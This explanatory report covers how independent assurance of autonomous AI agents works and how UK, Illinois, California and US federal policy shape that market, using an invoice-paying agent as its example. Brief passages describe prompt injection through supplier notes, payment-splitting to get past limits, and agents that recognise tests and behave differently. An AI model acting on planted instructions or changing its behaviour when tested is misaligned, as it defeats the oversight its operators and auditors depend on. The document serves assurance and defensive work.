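# Third-party assurance for autonomous AI agents: how the market is being built and how agents are verified

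## What is third-party assurance, and what makes an autonomous agent hard to assure?

Third-party assurance means that an independent organisation (the assurer) checks whether an AI system does what its maker or user claims, and reports the result to people who have to rely on it. The term "assurance" comes from accountancy and has since spread to cyber security and quality management. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the resulting data against agreed benchmarks, and communicating the outcome in a form that others can use. The benchmarks need to be shared because if an assurer invents new ones for each client, outsiders can't tell whether a pass is more than a favourable opinion. The guidance therefore treats work done without common standards as advice rather than assurance.

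An AI agent is a model connected to software, tools, memory and permissions so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal, whereas much AI software only produces an answer for a person to act on. Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and pays it. No person approves payments of up to £5,000 beforehand. The manufacturer bought the agent from a software vendor, which rents the agent's language model from an AI developer. The manufacturer's bank, insurer and suppliers all have reason to ask whether the arrangement works, but none of them can inspect its inner workings.

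### Who checks, and what document comes out

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such checks, classifies them by who performs them. In a first-party check, the provider or owner of a thing examines it, as when the vendor tests its own agent before sale. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest, as when the manufacturer tries out the agent before buying it. Regulators that protect consumers also count as second parties, because they represent users. A third-party check comes from an organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result.

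Whether an audit is independent depends on who controls the auditor. If the vendor hires a consultant who works on its behalf and under its direction, the consultant's audit is still a first-party check. The labels also depend on the claim being checked. Once the manufacturer runs the agent and assures its bank that the agent is safe, it is vouching for its own system, so a review by its internal audit team is not an outside opinion. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which sets out plans for a market in these services, gives two reasons for bringing in outsiders: they can verify independently, and they have skills that many firms lack in house.

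People often use four words for the checking itself as if they were interchangeable.

| Activity | Who examines | What they examine | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer, the operator or an assurer | What a system does or can do under set conditions | Test results, with a record of how the tester got them |
| Audit | An independent examiner | Claims, systems and practices, against criteria fixed beforehand | A report with findings and usually an opinion |
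| Certification | A certification body | A person, process, product or management system, against a standard | A certificate with a stated scope |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body, such as the UK Accreditation Service | The certifier, tester or inspector | A formal finding that this body is competent and impartial for named activities |

A buyer who confuses these can make a serious mistake. For example, a vendor's certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, covers how the vendor runs its AI work. It is not evidence that a particular agent pays the right supplier. Accreditation is even less direct evidence about the agent, because it concerns the body that issued the certificate. Even a certificate for the right object gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, as ISO/IEC point out.

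The meaning of "evaluation" varies. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK public bodies, uses the word only for the model layer and uses "testing" for the whole system around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, to include the organisation that runs the system. It distinguishes evaluation from verification, which confirms one specific claim, and an audit, as the paper defines it, normally draws on both. So a reader told that an agent "passed its evaluation" needs to find out what the evaluation covered.

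### The parts of an agent

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, describes the parts of an agent in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). An agent consists of one or more models and a scaffold, the software that gives the models their instructions, tools and memory and runs their actions. The invoice agent's tools are connections to the email inbox, the purchase-order database, the list of approved suppliers and the bank. Its memory holds past invoices and notes on how each supplier does business.

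An agent's permissions determine what it may do. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), authorisation means that someone approves the agent to act and keeps its permissions correct for as long as it runs, including when it hands work to another agent.

These parts work in a loop. The scaffold gives the model its instructions and an invoice, and the model outputs a request to look up an order. The scaffold runs the lookup and returns the result. The loop continues until the invoice is paid or referred to a person. On the DRCF's five-level scale of autonomy, this makes the agent an "operator", a system that completes a bounded workflow from end to end once someone has authorised it. In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at this level or the level below, where an assistant proposes steps and a person carries them out.

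Testing the model alone is not enough to assure an agent, because the agent's behavior also depends on the software around the model. A model can be excellent at spotting duplicate invoices when it sees both copies, but the agent will still pay twice if the scaffold gives the model one invoice at a time. A payment tool that retries after a dropped connection can also pay twice, even if the model makes no mistake. Conversely, a model that follows a forged instruction to change a supplier's bank details does no harm if the payment system refuses any account that is not on the approved list. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a whole system drawn from the study of one part.

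It matters where the £5,000 limit is set for the same reason. The model will probably follow a limit written into its instructions, but a limit built into the payment system holds whatever the model outputs. Testing the model cannot show which arrangement is in place.

Assurance of a deployed agent also depends on assurance of the model underneath it. Brundage and colleagues cover only the companies that develop the most capable models, which would exclude the manufacturer because it merely deploys one. Yet they hold that an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model or system it relies on. An assurer of the invoice agent may have to disclose that it took the developer's word for part of its assessment.

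### What the operator might want checked

The most obvious claim to assure is accuracy, meaning that the agent pays the right supplier the right amount, once. Nobody can check this claim until it specifies a population, a period and a threshold, for instance that at least 99.5% of payments between January and March agreed with the order, the invoice and the record of goods received. Even this specific claim covers only past payments. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that claims about past events are true, from validation, which confirms that claims about a future use are plausible. An assurer can verify claims about last quarter's payments, but the bank and the insurer care about next quarter's, for which the assurer can offer only validation, the weaker form of confirmation.

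The operator will also claim that the agent stays within its authority, meaning that it pays nothing above £5,000 without approval and pays nobody outside the approved list. The claim should cover ways around the limit, such as splitting a £9,000 bill into two payments of £4,500, each of which looks proper on its own.

Resistance to fraudulent documents is a separate matter because someone is trying to make the agent fail. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) analyses a similar agent that matches invoices and flags exceptions but does not pay. Two of the faults in the paper also apply to the invoice agent. In one, known as indirect prompt injection, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to suppress a warning. In the other, a fraudster resubmits a genuine invoice with new payee details. The paper also describes a member of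 staff rewriting the exception log afterwards, which would undermine the evidence for every other claim. The study did not test a deployed agent, but it shows why an assurer has to ask who could have altered the records.

The final difficulty is shutdown. In its guidance to public agencies on AI agents, the Australian Government asks for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning, so that staff can halt a system quickly, contain the harm and restore the last known safe state. For the invoice agent, the hard cases are payments already queued when someone triggers the kill switch and login credentials that still work afterwards. Rolling back the ledger would not recover money that has already left the bank.

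### Why autonomy makes the work harder

In an accounts department, the clerk who approves each payment also catches errors. Without the clerk, mistakes pile up until someone reconciles the books. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a scale with four dimensions: how loosely people have specified the objective, how directly the system affects the world, how strongly it pursues a goal, and how far ahead it plans. Their procurement agent scores high on all four, whereas a program that rates applications for a human decision-maker scores low on all four and needs only a conventional model audit.

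The number of steps adds a difficulty that simple arithmetic brings out. Say that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, that errors at different steps are independent, and that any error spoils the run for good. The chance of a clean run of *n* steps is then 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(clean run) = 0.99ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error, a 50% chance of completing 69, and a 37% chance of completing 100. To complete 100 steps without an error 99% of the time, it would need about 99.99% reliability per step, or one error in 10,000 steps. At 99% per step, a company that processes 1,000 invoices a month, with ten steps per invoice, would have about 96 to correct.

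Real agents depart far from both assumptions. If the error rate is still 1% at every step but errors may be related, the chance of an error-free 100-step run can be anywhere from zero to 99%. It is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, and zero if every run contains exactly one error. Errors in invoice work probably cluster, because an odd layout from one supplier will cause trouble at several steps and again the following month. More than 37% of runs would then be error-free, but the damage would be concentrated on a few suppliers whom a small random sample could easily miss.

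If the agent or the software around it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of a 100-step run with no unrepaired errors rises to about 90%. But an uncaught error can make later steps worse, as when the agent stores a wrong supplier number in memory and relies on it for weeks. The DRCF and the Australian Government both list such cascading errors among the risks of agents. The 37% figure is therefore not a forecast for any particular agent, but it does show that a score for single steps is a poor guide to performance on whole tasks, so an assurer has to test complete runs.

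Testing complete runs is difficult because the agent's actions are real. An assurer can hardly send real money to a fake supplier three hundred times, so it has to build a copy of the bank and the inbox, then account for how the copy differs from the original. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that once an agent can cause effects outside itself, its failures become failures of a system, and neither a well-behaved model nor testing before release can guard against them on its own.

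The agent is also open to outsiders, since anyone who knows the manufacturer's invoice address can send it text. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may also behave differently when it works with other agents than it did alone, and that in the worst case it may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

An agent can also change after it has been tested. The developer may update the model, the vendor may rewrite part of the scaffold, or the manufacturer may connect a new tool. Any of these changes can make the agent behave differently from what the assurer observed. The UK public-sector framework therefore calls for retesting at every change, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

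### How an engagement runs

Before examining the agent, the assurer agrees with the manufacturer which claims are in scope, what would count as meeting them and which version of the agent they cover, since an audit needs criteria fixed in advance. Brundage and colleagues want the assurer to help set the measures, because a company that chooses its own can choose ones it is sure to pass. The contract also settles what the assurer may publish and what it may see. The assurer's access limits how much confidence the result can justify.

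Next the assurer documents how the agent is set up. In the seven-step protocol that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose, the assurer inventories the agent's identities, tools, credentials and memory, along with every system it can act on, and compares the inventory with the company's own access records. The assurer also maps who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party, and lists the models and safeguards actually loaded when the agent runs. The inventory would be worthwhile even if it found only a forgotten credential that let the invoice agent make payments of up to £50,000.

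The assurer then collects evidence from design documents, records of past changes, staff interviews and run logs. Each run log records the instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results of a single run. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to include a statement of whether the observation was complete, what population it came from and what was left out. For example, an authentic export of the payment log may cover only the first half of the month because it stopped at a file-size limit on the 14th.

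The assurer then tests the agent in a copy of its working environment, first on ordinary invoices, then on duplicates, altered payee details and notes with planted instructions. The assurer also orders a shutdown while payments are queued.

A named person at the assurer decides what conclusions the test results support. Ghanem and Al-Bander insist that this person must be able to withhold an opinion, and that an AI system must never issue one, even if AI did much of the testing. The manufacturer may correct factual errors but not negotiate the conclusions.

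The report gives the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The manufacturer's board receives the full report, while outsiders may get a summary or a redacted version. The report should also list its validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for the findings to hold. Here these might be the model version, the £5,000 limit and the set of connected tools. If the vendor swaps the model in the spring, the findings no longer describe the agent in use, and somebody has to re-examine it. If the engagement led to a certificate, the issuing body can suspend it until then or withdraw it.

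## What is the UK government paying for, and what does it expect in return?

Third-party assurance requires trained people, agreed tests and a client willing to give assessors access to its systems. In September 2025 the UK government concluded that the country was short of all three and set out a roadmap to fix this. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran AI policy, led the work.

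The government wants both economic growth and safety. It expects growth because the assurance industry creates jobs and because ministers expect companies to adopt AI faster once somebody independent has checked it. On safety, it thinks AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks may arrive soon, and it wants methods for finding the risks of such systems to be ready in time. The two aims are mostly compatible, but they can conflict. If an assurer examines the invoice agent and advises the manufacturer not to switch it on, the assurer has done the job well, but one fewer company has adopted AI.

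The case for public funding is that the assurance market falls short on its own. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a study DSIT commissioned from Frontier Economics, gives four reasons: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure. The invoice agent shows how each might work. The manufacturer can't easily tell a good assurer from a bad one. If it pays for a thorough check, its bank and suppliers benefit without contributing, so it will tend to buy less checking than the whole group would want. An assurer may hesitate to build tests for a type of agent that could be obsolete in two years. Every assurer would gain from common test methods, but none has much reason to write them alone.

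The government's own list is more practical. It names four barriers and attaches an action to each.

| Barrier | What the government found | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Buyers struggle to judge existing certificates in AI assurance, no body accredited by the UK Accreditation Service issues them, and technical standards are unfinished | A consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and prepare the ground for a profession |
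| Skills | Assurers have trouble hiring people who combine machine learning, law and governance, and nobody has settled what mix the work needs | A framework of skills and competencies |
| Information access | Clients hold back data and models to protect commercial secrets, or don't know what they ought to share | A map of what each kind of assurance needs to see, leading to guidelines |
| Innovation | Incentives to invest in new methods are weak, and developers and assurers have few places to work together | An AI Assurance Innovation Fund of £11 million |

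As evidence for the quality barrier, the government cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. This evidence is weaker than it looks. When DSIT reported the same finding a year earlier, it counted tools that "mention, recommend, or incorporate" such metrics, so the 38% may include tools that mention a harmful metric without using it.

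The government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance and chose to start with the people who carry it out. The roadmap excludes certification of AI products, so nothing in the plan would lead to a certification mark for the invoice agent itself.

The four actions also do not require or pay anyone to buy assurance. Frontier Economics had listed incentives for uptake among five areas where policy could help. DSIT's earlier plans included some work on demand, mainly an online platform and a free self-assessment tool that it hoped to build into government purchasing. But in March 2026 customers were still scarce in at least one important sector, defence and security. *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (techUK, 2026) reported that several factors were holding back demand as well as supply.

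### How big is the market?

The government puts the UK AI assurance market at 524 companies, which produced £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024 (DSIT, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, market study, November 2024). Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy in. The count covers all firms that DSIT believes supply any AI assurance goods or services: 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialists for whom assurance is a core business, and 33 companies that adopted AI and do assurance in house.

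Many of the 524 firms are not third-party assurers. Almost half (258) are developers, which may test only their own products, or in-house adopters, which mostly assess systems they use themselves. Even a specialist may sell training, advice or software without ever issuing an independent opinion. DSIT attributes £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion market to specialists, and the government acknowledges in its roadmap that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. The third-party market that the roadmap is meant to build is therefore probably well below £1 billion today, and nobody has published a separate figure for it.

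Shortly after giving the figure of 524 in the roadmap, the UK government writes that the November 2024 study identified 161 "UK-based assurance firms". That number does not appear in the study, no combination of the study's four categories adds up to it, and the government does not define it. It may be a narrower count from the underlying research, perhaps one that excludes firms for which assurance is a sideline. The better figures to use are 524, with its breakdown, or 84 for the specialists.

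The forecasts for 2035 differ by a factor of almost three. Frontier Economics arrived at £6.53 billion by assuming that the market will keep growing about as fast as it did in the previous five years, even if many of today's barriers remain. That figure does not depend on government action, and Peter Kyle, then the minister, wrote in his foreword to the study that the market could move beyond it "if action is taken". The roadmap's figure of £18.8 billion does depend on action, because it is what the market could reach if "barriers to widespread AI adoption" come down. The government does not show how it calculated that figure.

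The growth rates behind the two forecasts are easy to recover. If a market worth £1.01 billion in 2024 grows at a constant annual rate *g*, its value eleven years later is

V(2035) = £1.01 billion × (1 + g)¹¹

Annual growth, *g*, has to be about 18.5% for eleven years to reach £6.53 billion, or about 30.5% to reach £18.8 billion. The forecasts differ by about £12.3 billion a year by 2035, which is in effect the government's estimate of what removing the barriers is worth.

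The higher figure, £18.8 billion, would make assurance alone 1.6 times as large as the entire UK AI sector was in 2024. Perspective Economics' *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the sector's gross value added that year at £11.8 billion. Such growth is conceivable, since the sector doubled between 2023 and 2024 and DSIT expects the use of assurance to rise with the use of AI. But assurance now equals about 9% of the sector, and at that ratio an £18.8 billion assurance market would need an AI sector of about £220 billion. The ratio is rough because the two estimates come from separate studies.

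DSIT estimates that buyers might have been willing to spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more on assurance than suppliers earned. Since the estimate of today's unmet demand is so uncertain, the third digit of a forecast for 2035 is not meaningful.

The £18.8 billion forecast also depends on reducing barriers to AI adoption, whereas the roadmap's four actions address barriers within the assurance market. For example, a manufacturer might decide against an invoice agent because its own purchase orders are disorganised, and a better-trained assurer would not change that decision. The roadmap could therefore meet its aims without the forecast coming true.

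### What happened to the £11 million

Of the four actions, only the Innovation Fund had a stated budget. The government said the fund's first round would open for applications in spring 2026. For comparison, DSIT's earlier grant competition in this field, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, divided a little over £500,000 among four teams developing ways to audit AI for bias.

DSIT appears to have committed most of the money to a single project in January 2026, when it signed a contract for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives the contract's value as £10.5 million before VAT and £12.6 million with it, for work from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative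 supplier. Later that month, NPL announced that the Centre would deliver the Innovation Fund's objectives and called it a cornerstone of the fund.

That wording suggests, but does not confirm, that the Centre's budget comes out of the £11 million. If it does, £500,000 is left for everyone else, or nothing if the fund must also cover the VAT.

The open round probably did not take place in spring as promised. An OECD analyst revised the fund's entry in the organisation's database of AI policies on 28 July 2026. The entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), lists the fund as active but still says it "will issue" £11 million, and it mentions neither a call for applications nor any recipient. The entry may be out of date, so this is not proof. In *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the invitation to an event planned for 10 November 2026, NPL promised news of "future funding and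 support opportunities", so some money may still reach outside firms through NPL.

A measurement centre serves a different purpose from a round of grants, and there is a decent case for funding one. Suppose two assurers test the invoice agent, and one reports that 99.5% of payments were correct while the other reports 97%. The manufacturer can't tell whether they disagree about the agent, disagree about what counts as a correct payment, or just used different invoices. NPL proposes to work on this sort of problem by defining what a test measures and quantifying its uncertainty. A small firm has little reason to pay for such work, since its rivals would benefit just as much. But a start-up with a promising prototype for testing payment agents wanted a grant in spring 2026, and a centre still preparing to launch that autumn was no substitute for one.

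The contract requires the Centre to encourage new testing tools, run a research programme on evaluation and performance measures, help industry develop and validate assurance products, and coordinate knowledge sharing. By the time NPL issued the invitation, about seven months into the contract, it had appointed Stacie Hoffmann as head and organised the work into measurement science, support for industry, and coordination. The agenda included two short talks by NPL scientists on measurement protocols, one on protocols "in action". Some technical work was therefore evidently under way, although the agenda listed no finished tool or test method.

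DSIT's published targets for the Centre are modest. DSIT asks for at least three research outputs a year and at least three collaborative projects or industry events in total, and will also count external engagements. These targets measure activity, so the Centre could meet them with reports that no assurer uses.

The contract has no separate line for agents. Its closest item is a focus on "highly capable AI systems", which could equally mean agents or models that only answer questions. Spending on agents could therefore be anywhere from none to most of the £10.5 million.

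### A competition for agent security

The only clearly labelled offer of money for checking agents comes from a different programme, Sovereign AI. This government venture invests in British AI companies and helps them find customers. On 31 August 2026 it opened a scheme that gives public bodies up to £100 million to buy research and development from start-ups and smaller firms. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) lists four opening challenges: productivity in the health service, efficient computing, AI for defence, and the security and resilience of agents. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber security, is the partner for the challenge on agents.

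In *Procurement*, Sovereign AI asks for a way to manage the risks of "specific agents in specific contexts". The method must be based on evidence, automated if possible, and usable by a company's chief information security officer to make decisions. It must cover resilience as well as cyber security. For the invoice agent, resilience would include handling a bank connection that drops halfway through a payment, and cyber security would include handling a supplier's note that contains hidden instructions. Applicants may also, or instead, propose ways to reduce the risks through agent design, monitoring and controls. Sovereign AI prefers solutions that many organisations could adopt, such as those built on open-source software.

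This work is sensible, and focusing on a specific agent in a specific setting avoids the mistake of judging a whole system by its model. But the intended user is the operator's own security chief. A manufacturer that uses such a tool to decide whether to run its agent is doing a first-party check, however good the tool is. The work would help third-party assurance only if independent assurers adopted the same methods or could verify the operator's results, and the brief requires neither.

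Contracts in the scheme run from £250,000 to £10 million, and Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) gives £1–3 million as the likely size of most. The money pays for development and trials before a product goes on general sale, and the companies keep the intellectual property.

On 2 December 2026 the government announced the scheme's first two winners. Arondite won £3.1 million for the defence challenge and Doubleword won £2 million for the computing challenge, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Neither award was for agents. The scheme had by then grown to £180 million. The next round was due to open on 7 December, but the announcement did not give its subjects. At the time of the announcement, the government had invited proposals for checking agents under the scheme but had announced no purchase.

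The Centre's funding is small relative to the government's ambition. Spread over four years, its £10.5 million comes to about £2.6 million a year. That is roughly 0.25% of the assurance market's current value added, or about £5,000 a year for each of the 524 firms. Arondite's contract alone is worth more than a year of the Centre's funding. The budget is respectable for a research programme in measurement, and good test methods could be worth far more than they cost because every assurer can use them. But it is hard to believe that this budget could raise growth from 18.5% to 30.5% a year. An assurance industry of £18.8 billion would need a very large number of companies with a reason to buy, and the roadmap includes no money to create that demand.

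### Who runs the policy now

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT when he became prime minister in July 2026. The government's page on the former ministry, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, lists the Cabinet Office, the culture and media department, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) as its successors. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, its fact sheet on the reorganisation, the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most advanced models.

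Policy on the assurance market most likely sits with BIST, though the evidence is indirect. NPL booked Catherine Page, a deputy director at BIST, to give the government's keynote at the launch of the Centre for AI Measurement. She leads on the adoption of AI across the economy and the growth of the AI sector, which are also the roadmap's goals for assurance. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, holds his post jointly in BIST and the Cabinet Office, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* explains.

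The roadmap itself still appears to be in place. In June 2026, shortly before the reorganisation, the trade body techUK reported in *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* that it had signed on as a delivery partner for the promised consortium. The Centre has a contract until 2030, and NPL's launch programme included a video address by Narayan. This amounts to the new government continuing commitments it inherited, which is weaker than a new promise, particularly for the parts of the roadmap that have no contract, such as the guidelines on information access.

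The reorganisation also costs money. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, had regarded DSIT as a rare example of a new department with a clear logic. According to Raconteur, the institute estimates that setting up a new department costs at least £15 million at the outset, and far more in lost productivity. On that estimate, one reorganisation costs more than the entire Innovation Fund. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned in the same article that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Such departures are a serious risk for a policy that depends on a few specialists.

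### Should the AI Security Institute anchor the market?

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, November 2026) argues that AISI should take on a larger role, and suggests that it anchor the UK's domestic assurance market. AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over models before release, so it depends on their goodwill. In September, the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute needs to be useful in other ways too.

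Two proposals would have the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) support the assurance market. The first builds on Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. With steady public support, Inspect could become the standard tool for assurance firms as well. New firms would then not have to build their testing software from scratch, and they could hire people who already knew Inspect. The second proposal is for AISI to help government departments buy assurance. Some uses of AI, especially in critical infrastructure, may call for domestic assurers that meet a demanding technical standard. AISI would help write the requirements, the UK Accreditation Service would confirm which firms met them, and departments would choose from the resulting list. Firms could also use their place on the list to win private clients.

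The second idea would address the gap in the roadmap by bringing in paying customers. It would also take AISI well beyond its present work. In the roadmap, the UK government describes the institute's scope as the security risks of advanced AI and the evaluations that developers carry out, rather than assurance across the whole chain of companies that build and use AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that a wider role would need a deliberate political decision.

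They make two errors with their supporting figures, though neither damages the main argument. They link 12,500 jobs to the cluster of organisations around AISI, but that number comes from DSIT's 2024 count of everyone who works in UK assurance, including staff at AI developers. They also give 2030 as the date for the roadmap's forecast of nearly £20 billion, which is for 2035. Their claim that no other public body is better placed is more doubtful, since NPL already has a four-year contract to support assurance firms and coordinate the sector.

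The paper warns that AISI must not overstretch its technical staff, described as its most critical asset. It recommends that AISI avoid funding research or leading the use of AI in the public sector. According to the paper, a shift away from testing models before release should also free some capacity. Letting more firms rely on Inspect would add support work but little else, because AISI already maintains it for its own purposes. Developing requirements for assurers would put more strain on staff. An agent that pays invoices and one that helps to run a power grid fail in different ways, and each set of requirements would take up experts who could otherwise be testing new models. If ministers do widen AISI's role, they would do well to start with a single use in critical infrastructure and leave general measurement methods to NPL.

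## Which laws, public programmes and insurers elsewhere create demand for assurance?

The UK roadmap helps assurers supply their services but doesn't require anyone to buy them. Elsewhere, demand can come from laws that make audits compulsory, companies that promise to have them, public bodies that arrange trial engagements, and insurers that refuse to cover untested systems. Illinois has the clearest legal duty to hire an independent auditor, but it applies only to companies that build the largest AI models.

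### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. It was the first to make them hire an outside auditor.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every "large frontier developer" to retain an auditor each year. A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It must also have had revenue, together with its affiliates, of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The developer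 must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may not see the first reports until well into 2028 or later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety section, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The audit also covers the reports that accompany new models and the developer's public statements about risk.

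But the Act leaves the developer to choose its own thresholds, so a company with a lax framework could follow it and receive a clean report. The framework is public, though, so outsiders can criticise it, and the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Still, a clean Illinois audit will mean that a company did what it said it would do and met its reporting duties, not that an independent expert found the model safe.

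The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety, but the Act doesn't require accreditation. The developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The state receives only a redacted report.

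A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity probably matters more than the fine.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers some autonomous behaviour, including a model doing something without meaningful human oversight that would be theft if a person did it. But the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If the invoice agent handles 1,000 invoices a month and misdirects every one at the £5,000 limit, the loss is £5 million a month, far below the threshold. A flaw in a model that thousands of companies use for payments could conceivably reach it, and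 the model's developer would be responsible for assessing that risk.

### California regulates the auditors

California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, and neither requires anyone to have an audit. The first, the California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risk. Applicants will have to submit their proposed metrics and methods, along with proof of their qualifications. The agency must also decide when to suspend or end a designation, for instance over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cyber security.

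SB 813 covers AI systems in general, so an agent's vendor or operator could hire one of these organisations. The bill expressly allows developers, deployers and operators not to hire one. Senator McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework.

Earlier drafts of the law gave developers a much stronger reason to buy assurance. One would have given developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant to such a claim but doesn't decide it. This is fairer to victims, because a company can't block a claim with a certificate from a lenient auditor, but it also makes an audit worth less to the company that pays for it.

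The second law, the California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors will have to disclose the standards they use, keep their evidence for ten years, and describe in their reports any gaps in the access or information they had.

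A registered auditor can't audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the subject of the audit. The final version of the law also forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a client while the audit is under way, but they could start one soon after signing the report. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting the law's independence standards, which gives accountancy firms an easier way into the market.

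Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the day California's criteria fall due, a year before the California register has to open. The first compulsory audits may therefore go to firms that no state has vetted. Once the register opens, its rules might apply to some of the Illinois work, because California requires large developers to publish a similar framework and an auditor could be examining the same controls for both states. But AB 1405 protects audits that other laws already require, so regulations or a court may have to settle whether the register's rules apply.

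### The White House collects promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The law firm briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, partly to stop them hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator examines the same controls, and a board committee oversees the whole arrangement.

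The accord creates demand for assurance through the companies' promise to use an external auditor, but it leaves them a lot of freedom in how they do so. It appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, two companies could both keep their promise by hiring different firms to examine different things.

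Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before the standards for the audits are ready. Hiring them early could be useful if they help to write the standards, but they would then be judging controls they had helped to design.

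On these dates, the accord is still a year ahead of the Illinois audit duty. A signatory that hires a competent auditor now could use the same firm in 2028, but the accord itself probably won't satisfy Illinois because it is voluntary and has no common method. The state can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules only if the federal text requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

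The accord could also affect companies that never signed it. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct over time. If six leading developers hire external auditors and a seventh doesn't, a claimant could cite this as evidence of carelessness. The argument is weaker against a manufacturer that uses an invoice agent, because the accord concerns frontier model developers.

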